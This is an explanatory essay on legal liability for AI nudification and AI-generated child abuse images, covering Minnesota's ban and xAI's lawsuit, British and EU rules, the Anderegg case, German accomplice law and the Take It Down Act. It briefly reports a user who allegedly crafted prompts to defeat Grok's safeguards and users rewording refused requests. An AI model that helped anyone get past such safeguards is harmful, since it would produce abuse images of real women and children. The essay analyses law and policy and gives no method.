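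To "nudify" is to alter or generate an image of an identifiable person so that it shows an intimate part that the original photo didn't. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the person depicted. The law takes its broad definition of "intimate part" from an older Minnesota statute. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* quotes the definition as the "primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast of a human being". So the law probably covers many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January.

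The text doesn't require that the company knew about the image, intended it or was careless, and it applies whether or not the woman agreed. Jeff Kosseff, a law professor interviewed in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), calls this "basically strict liability".

The ban exempts only services that require a user's "technical skill", meaning that a human must use substantial skill and judgement to shape the output. Ordinary photo-editing software therefore stays legal, even though a patient person can make a fake nude with it. An open-weight model run at home is a harder case. Installing it may take some expertise, but the exemption requires skill in shaping the picture, and typing a sentence probably isn't enough.

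The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The money goes to a state account for crime victims, according to *Nudification technology*, a summary for legislators (Davis and Pampuch, 2026). The woman in the picture can sue separately for up to three times her actual losses, plus punitive damages, legal fees and a court order. The law does not change section 230, so a company could still try to use it as a defence.

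The maximum penalty of $500,000 per image is far more than the $5,000 of harm per image assumed in the earlier worked example. The filter in that example left 1,000 images a year, so the service could owe $500m for $5m of harm. A judge could set a much lower penalty. A high maximum also makes some sense if the state misses most violations. If it discovers one image in 100, a $500,000 penalty averages $5,000 across all the images, which matches the assumed harm. But a company deciding whether to keep a feature has to consider the worst case.

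### What xAI changed for Minnesota users

xAI chose to withdraw the feature. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the company said it had disabled nudification for users in the state and placed Minnesota-specific restrictions on Grok Imagine. xAI also reported that moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota users had risen by more than 10 per cent.

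The law almost certainly caused these changes, which applied only in Minnesota and followed the law's start date. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that xAI told the court it acted out of concern about fines. The company made the changes before any judge had decided whether the law was valid, which is good evidence that the threat of deployer liability can quickly change what a large company offers.

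It is much weaker evidence that fewer women were harmed. The 10 per cent figure comes from xAI and has no independent measurement to support it, and Ticong doesn't give the starting rate needed to interpret it. If Grok had been blocking 50 of every 1,000 editing prompts, a 10 per cent rise would mean five more blocked, or 100 more if xAI meant ten percentage points. Some of the increase could also come from people rewording a refused request and trying again.

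The figure also doesn't show which prompts Grok began to refuse. xAI's rules already prohibited nudifying real people, and the company told the appeals court that Grok Imagine had "rigorous protections" against it. If those protections worked, the extra refusals were mostly of pictures that xAI considered acceptable, such as men without shirts, but if they sometimes failed, the extra refusals may have stopped real abuse. xAI had some reason to prefer the first explanation, since it was arguing that the law suppresses lawful images.

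Users could also have gone elsewhere. Before they voted, legislators received material reporting 200 million visits to just 16 nudification websites in the first half of 2024. A Minnesotan whose request Grok refused could use one of those sites, run a model on a home computer or disguise his location. To measure the law's effect, a researcher could compare traffic to such sites from Minnesota and from a state such as Wisconsin, before and after 1 August, along with reports from victims in both states.

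### Two refusals and an unexplained injunction

xAI sued the attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July and asked two days later for an emergency order to stop enforcement. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. Frank (2026), in *Order*, pointed out that the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and reasoned that such a delay suggests the harm isn't immediate.

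On 4 September, the judge also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement while the case continued. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the ruling, in which Frank wrote that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have acted sooner, and that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State". xAI had warned that it would face fines and lose money and users, but the judge found that it hadn't shown these losses were likely to happen soon. xAI had already changed its product in Minnesota to comply with the ban, which made the losses harder to show.

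Neither refusal decided whether the law is constitutional. Frank called the constitutional questions complex and said he would address them when he considered the state's motion to dismiss.

xAI appealed at once, and on 2 October the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which includes Minnesota, granted the injunction. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) describes the order as one sentence with no reasons. Courts usually consider the chance of winning before they grant an injunction, so the appeals judges may have thought that xAI had a good case. They may also have disagreed with Frank about the delay, which xAI disputed. In February the same court had upheld the refusal of an injunction against Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, because, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*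 (2026) reports, the legislator who requested it had waited 16 months. Three months is a lot shorter, so the two decisions don't necessarily conflict.

The scope of the pause is also uncertain. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters story, says the order put the law on hold, but xAI had originally asked Frank to bar enforcement only against itself. The attorney general is the only defendant, and an injunction normally binds only the parties to a case, so a woman depicted in a fake nude might still be able to sue under the law.

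That risk gives xAI a reason to keep the restrictions. Neither MPR News nor Bot Mutiny reported whether xAI had restored the feature in Minnesota. If xAI did restore it after the threat of fines was gone, that would be stronger evidence of deterrence than the August change alone.

### Is a ban on a tool a ban on speech?

xAI accepts that Minnesota may prohibit people from distributing fake nudes of someone who hasn't consented. Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech*, summarise its complaint, which is that the law goes much further. It covers images that the person in them wanted or even made, it covers body parts that people routinely show in public, and it has no safe harbour for a company that tries in good faith to prevent abuse. One of xAI's examples is a picture of two politicians, J.D. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers.

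American courts judge a restriction on speech mainly by whether it depends on the speech's content. If it does, the state normally has to show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Otherwise, the law need only avoid burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Because xAI has challenged the whole law before the state has enforced it, xAI must also show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial relative to its legitimate ones. That is hard when many of the images at issue are CSAM, which the Constitution doesn't protect.

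Minnesota first replies that xAI isn't speaking, because it provides a tool and its users make the pictures. The state adds that xAI can't defend those users' rights, because it forbids them to nudify people and has sued at least one of them. This second argument is persuasive for a user who wants a fake nude of a colleague, but less so for one who wants a picture of a shirtless governor, because xAI would willingly sell him that picture.

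The state then argues that the law regulates what a tool can do, and compares it to bans on software that breaks the copy protection on films. But those bans apply regardless of the film's content, while Minnesota's law applies only if the finished picture shows certain parts of the body. The state answers that nudity isn't a message in itself, that the law treats politicians and pop stars alike, and that its purpose is to prevent harm. Courts have accepted similar reasoning for restrictions on nude dancing, but it isn't obvious that they'll extend it to pictures.

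On consent, the state says that an adult who wants a nude photo of herself can take one. But the definition covers more than nude photos. Suppose a clothing shop lets customers upload a photo and see themselves in a swimsuit. The customer has agreed, nobody else sees the picture, and the inner thigh in it looks like hers. On a plain reading, the shop has broken the law. The state supports this reading in its brief, where it says that the ban covers a tool's depiction of a fully clothed person in a Speedo.

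Minnesota's reply on satire has a similar weakness. The state says the ban exempts parody because nobody would believe it. But the statute's test is whether a viewer would believe that the body part belongs to the person. Viewers could know that Pritzker never wrestled Christie and still believe the chest is his.

A practical reason to ignore consent, though, is that a deployer can't check it. Levy and Ortutay describe a Texas law that makes the owner of a website or app liable if they knew there was no consent, or if they failed to remove the image promptly once told. That protects the swimsuit shop, but it also protects a nudification site that never asks about consent, at least until somebody complains. The brief cites a study in which fewer than half of nudification apps asked. Minnesota's rule covers sites that don't ask, but it also blocks some lawful pictures.

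xAI's complaint about liability despite safeguards is harder to dismiss. The state replies that xAI plainly knows how to detect abuse, since it counts so much of it, and has still failed to stop the flood. This may be a fair criticism of xAI. It doesn't explain why a company with an excellent filter should face the same maximum penalty for one failure.

The state has a stronger argument for not relying on laws against prompters and distributors. Removal rules help only after somebody has found the picture, and according to testimony in the brief, more than half of victims don't know who made it. xAI's own figures support the point. Gizmodo reports that by July the company had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 214 suspensions, close to the one-in-200 chance of being caught in the invented example. The comparison is loose,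 because more arrests may follow and some suspended users may not have committed a crime.

Kosseff thinks xAI has strong arguments, and that the most important is probably that the law has no exception for consent. He also thinks Minnesota's law is easier to defend than California's restrictions on election deepfakes, because those restricted political speech. A court blocked much of the California restrictions. Adding a consent exception and some credit for good safeguards to Minnesota's law would remove much of xAI's case, but would also make the law easier to evade.

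### General-purpose models in Britain and the EU

Minnesota's law applies to services that let users nudify people. It makes no distinction between a website built to undress women and a model like Grok, which can also restore family photographs and draw colouring pages.

Britain based its ban on the tool's purpose. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make or supply a nudification tool, and a separate offence covers tools that generate CSAM. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament in January that the new offence would cover tools designed to create non-consensual intimate images. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, worried that it would miss multi-purpose tools such as Grok. A test based on design suits a criminal law, since few people would want to imprison an engineer because someone else misused a photo editor.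 But it gives the maker of a general-purpose model an obvious defence, and leaves such models to be regulated mostly by the online safety duties that Britain is extending to chatbots.

The EU added its prohibition to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Under the deal that negotiators reached in May 2026, companies may not sell or offer systems meant to create CSAM or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They also may not offer systems that lack reasonable safety measures against creating such images. The deal gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines for prohibited practices under the Act can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The prohibition also covers "deployers" who use a system to make the images, but the Act's definition of that word excludes people using AI for private purposes, so it wouldn't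 usually cover the man with the holiday photo.

The three approaches would probably treat the same services as follows.

| Service | Minnesota | Britain's section 99 | EU prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website built to make fake nudes | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| General-purpose model with no real safeguards | Liable | Probably not, unless a court finds that it was designed for this | Liable |
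| General-purpose model whose good filter fails once | Liable | Not liable | Probably not liable |

The EU rule resembles negligence, so building a good filter gives a company some protection. In Minnesota the only sure protection is to remove the capability, as xAI said it did. The European approach leaves more room for the swimsuit shop, but regulators will have to decide which safeguards are reasonable, and people who want fake nudes will keep finding ways around them. The AI Act also gives the woman in the picture no claim for damages, so even when a regulator fines the company, she would have to sue under another law.

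## Child sexual abuse material: the person who prompts and the maker of the model

Consent causes much of the difficulty in the case over Minnesota's law, but it is irrelevant to CSAM because a child can't consent. Few people dispute that someone who asks a model for a sexual image of a real child should face prison. Lawmakers and courts disagree more about images that show no real child. They also disagree about whether the people who adapt a model to produce CSAM, or the company that trained it, should be criminally liable.

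### What American law punishes

The American rules come from Supreme Court decisions about films and photographs, which the opinion in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) sets out. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state can't punish someone for keeping obscene films at home, although it can punish people who sell them. Roughly, a work is obscene if it appeals to an unhealthy sexual interest, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way by community standards, and has no serious value.

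In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court let states ban the sale of sexual images of children even when the images aren't obscene. It reasoned mainly that making the images involves abusing the children in them, circulating them adds to the harm, and selling them pays for more abuse. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) applied similar reasoning to possession at home, letting states punish viewers to try to shrink the market.

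In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to computer-generated images that only appeared to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The government had argued that abusers could use such images to seduce children, but the Court replied that the state can't ban speech for adults just because a child might see it. The government also said the images encouraged abuse, but the Court found that it had shown only a remote connection. The government claimed that generated images kept the market for real ones alive, and the Court answered that few people would risk prison by abusing a child if a fictional picture would do. The government also said prosecutors would struggle to tell real images from generated ones, but the Court held that this didn't justify suppressing lawful speech.

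Two important bans remain. The first covers innocent photos of real children altered to look sexual. The Court did not consider this ban in 2002, but it described such images as closer to those in *Ferber*. The second, which Congress passed in 2003, covers obscene images of minors, even if the minor doesn't exist. Someone who uses a chatbot to make sexual images of a real child therefore can't rely on the 2002 decision. They have a better argument when the child doesn't exist, but only if the image isn't obscene or they merely keep it at home.

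### Anderegg and the right to keep an image at home

In October 2023, Instagram's parent company reported that a user seemed to have sent AI-generated abuse images to a minor. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. Prosecutors say he made the images on his own laptop with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with sending them to a child under 16. They concede that the images show no real child.

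The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge. On 25 August 2026, a unanimous panel of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, upheld that dismissal in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026). The government argued that *Stanley* didn't apply because Anderegg's laptop and software had crossed state lines. The judges noted that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. They also refused to limit *Stanley* to images of adults, because that decision was based on the privacy of the home.

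The Supreme Court had rejected the government's other arguments in 2002. That decision left room for stronger evidence that generated images lead to the abuse of children, but the government didn't offer any, and the judges reviewed the research themselves and found it inconclusive. They expressed misgivings about applying a 24-year-old precedent to modern image generators but said they had to follow it.

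The ruling gives limited protection. Anderegg still faces the other three charges, including one for producing the images. Receiving such images from someone else can also be a crime. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit appeals court rejected a challenge to a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity even when the children are fictional. Almost everyone who has such an image either made or received it, so the Seventh Circuit's rule matters most when prosecutors can prove that someone kept an image but not how they got it.

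A right to keep material that one may not make or receive is odd, and the Supreme Court might resolve the inconsistency either by allowing a ban on possession or by protecting making and receiving as well. In *Clarence Thomas offers a path to ban realistic AI child abuse images*, Von Spakovsky and Peluso (2026) want the Court to allow the ban. They rely on Justice Thomas's separate opinion from 2002, in which he wrote that if technology ever made it impossible to prove that images showed real children, the government might have a compelling reason to restrict some lawful images too.

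The best evidence that this has happened would be cases that failed because a defendant claimed that photographs of real children were AI-generated. In a separate opinion that one colleague joined, Lee asked the Supreme Court for guidance and cited evidence that generated images burden investigators. A burden is a weaker reason than impossibility, but a serious one if police spend time looking for children who don't exist.

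Lee also raised an argument that the government hadn't made. Researchers have found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset for training image generators, so demand for generated images might increase demand for real ones to train on. The child-protection group PACT makes a similar point in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*. The argument is strongest against an adapter who deliberately collects abuse images, and weaker against a man who uses a general-purpose model, since he didn't choose its training data and the developer could have removed those images.

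The government lost its appeal and would need the Supreme Court to restore the charge. The normal 90-day deadline to ask was 23 November, but the Court can extend it by up to 60 days. It is unclear whether the government has applied. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026) said the case would probably reach the Court. On 10 November, Calvert's *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) was still calling on the justices to clarify the law.

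### Britain punishes making and keeping

British law doesn't protect private possession in this way. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs however they were made, and a 2009 Act covers other prohibited images of children, such as drawings. According to the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), creating, possessing or distributing AI-generated abuse images was already illegal before the new Act. On the facts alleged in Wisconsin, a British prosecutor could charge Anderegg with possession as well as the other offences.

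In October 2024, a court in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison. He had used AI to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images, some for customers who knew the children. The case shows that prompters can be punished severely, but the sentence isn't a guide to the penalty for generating images alone, because Nelson also sold the images and encouraged other men to rape children.

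### What xAI's suit against a user adds

On 14 July 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The company alleges that he used Grok to generate CSAM in breach of xAI's terms of service, and that he designed his prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. It wants damages and a permanent court order against him. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the lawsuit as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output.

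xAI also wants Harwood to cover what his alleged victims' lawsuits cost it, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) explains. The claim relies on an indemnity clause, a promise by users to reimburse the company for losses that they cause. If the clause works, the deployer pays the victims first and then collects from the prompter.

In practice, xAI would probably collect very little under the clause, because few prompters could pay what a group of victims might win. The threat of debt also adds little deterrence for someone who already risks a long prison sentence. If prompters were rich, xAI could use the clause to pass on to them the cost of its own weak safeguards. A court might refuse to enforce the clause for that reason, particularly as Musk had publicly joined in the craze for Grok's bikini pictures.

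A contract claim has some advantages over a prosecution. The company only has to show that a breach is more likely than not, and it doesn't have to prove that an image meets the legal definition of CSAM. xAI's terms forbid "sexualizing or exploiting children", which is broad enough to cover lawful images. The First Amendment limits the state rather than private contracts, so a company could sue over an image that the government can't punish anyone for keeping. But any damages go to the company, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home may not have agreed to any such terms.

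A deployer can probably do more to deter prompters by helping the police to catch them. According to Techdirt, the Wyoming woman who joined the class action against xAI alleges that the company reported her stepfather to the American hotline but supplied only the original photo of her. She says it then didn't respond when police asked for the generated images and for connection records that would have helped to identify him.

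### Britain's new offence for adapters

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also makes it a crime, under section 72, to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning something made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images or making them easier to create. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In August 2026, the section was still marked as not yet in force in the official text, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*.

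Under the old law, police who found a specially adapted model on a man's computer could charge him only if they also found images or other evidence of a crime. Under section 72, having the model is enough. This lets police charge a man who has deleted his images, or who sells models and keeps no images. A website that unknowingly hosts such a model is protected from liability if it promptly removes the model after learning what it is.

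People who test models for safety could commit the offence themselves, because finding out whether a model can generate CSAM may require possessing one that does. They may also produce illegal images in the process. The Act therefore lets a minister authorise suitable organisations to possess these models for purposes such as testing. Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have separate defences. If the minister authorises only a few large companies, the law will still deter university researchers and small developers from testing for CSAM.

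The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" whose models offenders misuse. There are good reasons to hold the person who adapts a model liable but not its original developer. Someone who optimises a model to produce abuse images knows what it is for, and the result has no legitimate use outside authorised testing. The developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know that person or his plans, and a prison sentence is hard to justify without that knowledge. Someone who adapts models can also supply many offenders, so arresting him could do more good than arresting one of his customers. The factsheet says that some of these suppliers make large profits, and that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and has them removed, discovered a page linking to models of 128 named victims.

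But that page was anonymous. Adapters can work from any country and hide their names, so the police may catch few of them, while the developer has an office and a bank account. According to the factsheet, offenders adapt off-the-shelf models, so a developer's decisions about training data and release affect how easy this is. Section 72 gives the developer no reason to spend money on making it harder. The section also doesn't cover a general-purpose model that produces abuse images without any adaptation, unless someone made it for that purpose.

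Criminal law seems a poorer way to fill that gap than fines or damages, because the developer's fault is usually carelessness. Britain's plan to extend online safety duties to chatbots would cover developers that run their own services. Neither those duties nor section 72 would do much about a company that publishes a carelessly made model for others to download and run.

### When a supplier becomes an accomplice in Germany

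German law has no special offence for image generators, but it may hold the maker of a model liable as well as the user. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) asked two cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars who would be liable when a user generates CSAM. The two pairs first worked separately on hypothetical cases and then resolved their differences.

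In every case the user is the main offender, and the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the user. That person might be an independent developer, a researcher or the legal representative of a company, since a company can't itself commit a crime in Germany. The law punishes this offence only when it is intentional, so carelessness isn't enough. But intent includes recognising that a crime may happen and accepting the risk. Developers may therefore have intent if they expected abuse and released the model anyway, but not if they sincerely, though wrongly, trusted a filter to prevent it.

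The analysis varies the way a provider supplies the model and the strength of its safeguards. It reaches roughly these results.

| How users get the model | Up-to-date safeguards | No safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Liability unlikely if the safeguards are current at each request | Liability possible, and easier to prove if the provider learns of abuse and continues |
| Downloaded weights | Liability unlikely if the safeguards were current at the download | Liability possible, although the provider sees less of what users do |

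Strong safeguards reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates, and they are evidence that the provider didn't accept that risk. Without them, a prosecutor can argue that the provider knew what would happen and went ahead. Technical expertise makes that argument easier, since an expert can hardly claim not to have foreseen the harm. In practice, the test closely resembles negligence, even though the law officially requires intent.

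Hosting a model has mixed effects on liability. A host may discover abuse in its records, and once it knows, it must act quickly or risk becoming an accomplice. If it knowingly shares or sells the images, it may even be a main offender. But a host can also improve its filter, close an account or shut down the service. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues therefore recommend hosting over release. A provider that releases its model will learn less about abuse, but it can't fix copies that people already have.

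The timing rule is especially hard on open releases. Suppose a university group publishes a model in 2026 with the best safeguards available, and a man downloads it in 2029, when much better safeguards exist. On this analysis, the model's safeguards must be current in 2029. The group would have to keep updating the model or withdraw it, and withdrawal may be impossible if a permanent archive holds a copy. Courts might well decide that a researcher who took every precaution in 2026 never accepted the risk.

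If someone else has modified the model, responsibility shifts mainly to whoever modified it last. This is close to the British position, except that the original developer may still be liable. A ban on CSAM in the terms of use doesn't protect the provider, and may be evidence that the provider foresaw the crime. By contrast, xAI used its terms against Harwood. It would be bad if companies dropped such bans to avoid creating evidence, but they would gain little, since their expertise already suggests that they knew the risk.

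No court has tested this analysis, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no criminal case against a provider of generative AI. Their concern does have a precedent from 1998, when a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German business a suspended two-year sentence because customers could reach CSAM through the service. A higher court overturned the conviction, but German internet providers didn't get clear rules until 2007. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want legislators to clarify AI providers' duties sooner than that. They say new rules could explicitly require safeguards, or could exempt low-risk uses so that researchers and small firms don't commit crimes unintentionally.

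### Stability AI and the open release

Plaintiffs in the class action that the Wyoming woman joined are now also seeking damages from Stability AI, the company behind the open-weight model Stable Diffusion. Unlike xAI with Grok, the developer of a downloaded model doesn't see the request, run the computer or store the picture. The claims therefore come close to testing whether releasing a model can itself be a wrong against the people its users harm.

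The plaintiffs could argue that the model was defective because Stability could have removed sexual material from the training data or kept the parameters private. American courts normally judge a product's design as of the time it left the maker, so a developer wouldn't have to meet the standards in force at each later download, as it might in Germany. Stability filtered sexual images out of the training data for a later version of Stable Diffusion. A jury could take this as proof that a safer design was feasible, or that the company acted responsibly once it understood the danger.

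Stability could blame whoever modified the model, since manufacturers often escape liability when someone has substantially altered their product. That defence is weaker if the manufacturer could foresee the change, and developers publish open weights partly so that others can modify them. Section 230 would probably help Stability less than it helps a social network, because a program running on a user's own laptop is hard to describe as an online service.

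Causation may be the plaintiffs' biggest problem. With Grok, the company's records can link a picture to a request. A picture made on the offender's own computer leaves no record with the developer, and several companies have released versions of Stable Diffusion or similar models. A plaintiff might need that computer to show whose model he used. Even then, Stability could argue that he would have used a different model if it had not released its own.

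A victory for the plaintiffs would compensate some victims. By making Stability pay for harm done with downloaded copies, it would also give developers a reason to retrain, which they lacked in the earlier worked example. But it wouldn't remove any copies from private computers, and it could lead cautious developers to stop releasing models altogether while anonymous developers carried on.

### Why the state can't simply order a search

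Requiring every service to look for CSAM and report its users could make offenders harder to convict in the United States. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant, but it doesn't restrict private companies. Riana Pfefferkorn explains in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025) that prosecutions depend on this difference. The police can use what a company finds when it chooses to scan files, but if the state requires the scan, the company becomes the state's agent and a court may exclude the evidence as the result of a search without a warrant.

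Federal law therefore requires companies to report CSAM that they know about, but not to look for it. Some defendants challenge the searches that companies choose to run. In *United States of America v. Peter Braun*, in the Eastern District of Wisconsin, Braun tried to suppress evidence in a case involving the systems that Microsoft and Google use to find known abuse images. A magistrate judge recommended denying his request, and Braun objected. Such challenges would be much stronger if a law had ordered the companies to scan.

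Pfefferkorn thinks the Federal Trade Commission has already made this mistake. In September 2025, a judge approved a settlement that the commission and Utah had reached with Aylo, the owner of Pornhub. Aylo agreed to monitor its sites for CSAM and to pay Utah $5m, plus another $10m if it breaks the order. Pfefferkorn expects accused offenders to go free as a result. That may be too pessimistic, since a court could decide that Aylo agreed to the searches voluntarily, or admit the evidence because the police acted in good faith. But prosecutors would have to win one of those arguments in cases that used to be simple.

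AI deployers would face the same problem if a law or court order told them to scan users' prompts and photos for the police. A safer approach is to make a deployer liable for the images its model produces and let it decide how to prevent them. Even then, very large penalties might make a deployer's scans count as government searches. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches, even where federal rules allowed the tests without requiring them, because the government had encouraged the testing so strongly.

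The constraint matters much less if the aim is to prevent images rather than to convict users. A filter that refuses a request stops the model from producing the image, whether or not a court would admit the prompt as evidence. Liability for the deployer can therefore work without a state-controlled search, while holding the prompter liable usually depends on someone reporting him.

### What the rising numbers measure

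The Internet Watch Foundation found 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The factsheet puts the increase at 26,385 per cent, which means the charity found 13 in 2024. Across both years, the charity assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos. Its confirmed reports of abuse material of all kinds rose by only 7 per cent in 2025, to 311,610.

American figures are much larger. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the US hotline, received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in the first half of 2025. Most of the 2025 increase came from Amazon, which had searched material it collected for training AI models and reported what it found. Those reports mainly concerned images that were already online, so the increase doesn't mean that users were generating six times as many.

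The figures probably still reflect a real increase, because image and video models became much better and easier to use over the same period. But the number of reports depends on how many images people make and on what share of them somebody finds and reports. Suppose a new law halves the number of images from 10,000 to 5,000, while better detection raises the share reported from 5 to 20 per cent. Reports would double from 500 to 1,000, even though the law had worked. If companies stopped looking for the images, reports would fall even if abuse grew.

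The numbers are also least reliable where the law most needs to deter people. A hosted service can report its users, but nobody reports someone who generates images on their own computer and never shares them. If stricter rules for services push offenders towards downloaded models, reports could fall even if the number of images did not.

Arrest figures are a little more useful, because they give some idea of the risk a prompter faces. In 2026, xAI had sent the American hotline 73,604 reports by July, or about 300 for each arrest it knew of, although some reports may concern the same person. To find out whether the threat of prison deters people, researchers would need to know how many people consider making these images and decide against it. Anonymous surveys might give a rough answer, especially if researchers ran them both before and after Britain brings section 72 into force.

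## The Take It Down Act: liability for platforms that leave images up

Consent matters for intimate pictures of adults, and a platform can't tell from a picture whether the person shown gave it. Under the Take It Down Act, a US federal law that President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, that person can report that they didn't consent, and the platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture. The Act also makes it a crime to publish such a picture without consent. It therefore places liability on distributors, both the person who posts the picture and the platform that leaves it up, and not on the model's developer.

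Greeno (2025) traces the law to Aledo High School in Texas, where a student targeted nine girls with fake nudes. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the bill after families called for federal action. The criminal provisions took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare for their obligations.

### The crime of publishing

The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it an offence to knowingly use an online service to publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without her consent. The forgery must look authentic to a reasonable person, and it must not show something she chose to expose in public or commercially, or a matter of public concern. The publisher must also have intended or caused harm, which includes distress and damage to reputation. A man who posts a fake nude of a colleague as a joke can therefore be guilty if it distresses her. For pictures of minors,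 prosecutors have to prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Images that amount to CSAM stay under older laws, which carry much longer sentences.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months, or 30 if the victim is a minor. Courts must also order the offender to compensate the victim.

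The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 statute that covers exposed genitals, female nipples and sexual acts. That definition is narrower than Minnesota's and would leave out most of the bikini pictures Grok generated.

All of these offences require somebody to publish an image or threaten to. The man with the holiday photo commits no crime under the Act while the fake nude stays on his phone. Sharing it in a group chat probably counts as publishing, but the Act doesn't define the word, so a court may have to decide whether sending a picture to three friends is enough. A ban on creation would have been harder to defend under the First Amendment, because American courts protect what people keep at home. Without such a ban, women who learn that someone has made a picture like this of them have no federal offence to report.

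### What a platform must do

A valid request has four parts: a signature, enough information to find the picture, a brief statement that the person shown believes in good faith that she didn't consent to its publication, and contact details. Somebody she authorises can send the request. The platform must then remove the picture as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. It must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove any "known identical copies".

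This arrangement makes economic sense because searching every upload for pictures posted without consent would be expensive and often impossible, while deleting one picture after a complaint is cheap. The duty begins only when the platform has the information it needs.

The Act covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' content, including messages. It also covers sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images as part of their business. It excludes broadband providers, email, and services that mostly show content they selected, such as a film service with a comment section. Non-profits have to comply too.

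The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty and can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. Victims can't sue a platform under the Act, and section 230 still blocks most of the other suits they might bring. The law firm Reed Smith thinks violations will be easy to prove, since one complaint about a picture still online after a valid request would be enough. That may be too simple, because the Act penalises a failure to "reasonably comply", and a platform that missed one request in 10,000 could argue that it had reasonably complied.

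The removal of copies is the least certain part of the Act's takedown requirement. Platforms usually find copies by hashing, which turns a picture into a short code that a computer can compare with the codes of other files. An exact hash changes completely if someone crops the picture. A perceptual hash stays similar after small changes, but it can still miss edited pictures. Because platforms must look only for identical copies of a reported picture, the victim may have to report a cropped version separately, and may have to report the same picture again if somebody uploads it a month later.

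The FTC tells companies that they "must find and remove duplicate photos or videos", which is a little stronger than the statute's wording. But it only suggests using hashing to stop a picture from reappearing, and sharing hashes with other platforms through StopNCII.org for adults or a similar American service for children. A law firm's briefing, *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, notes that the FTC chairman's letters to platforms also went beyond the statute, for example by calling for a tracking number for each request.

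### An audit of X before the Act

The copyright safe harbour already gave American platforms a strong reason to act on complaints about copied songs and films, but section 230 left them little legal reason to remove fake nudes. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much this difference mattered on X.

Researchers generated nude pictures of five fictional women and used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, for a total of 50 posts. Posing as the women, they reported 25 posts through X's copyright form and 25 through its form for non-consensual nudity. X removed all the posts reported for copyright within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average. It removed none of the posts reported for non-consensual nudity in the 21 days that the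 researchers watched. X also temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group and took no action against the other five.

X removed all the copyright-reported pictures of each woman within minutes of each other, so it probably made about five decisions rather than 25. But even five removals to none would happen by chance less than once in a hundred times if the form made no difference.

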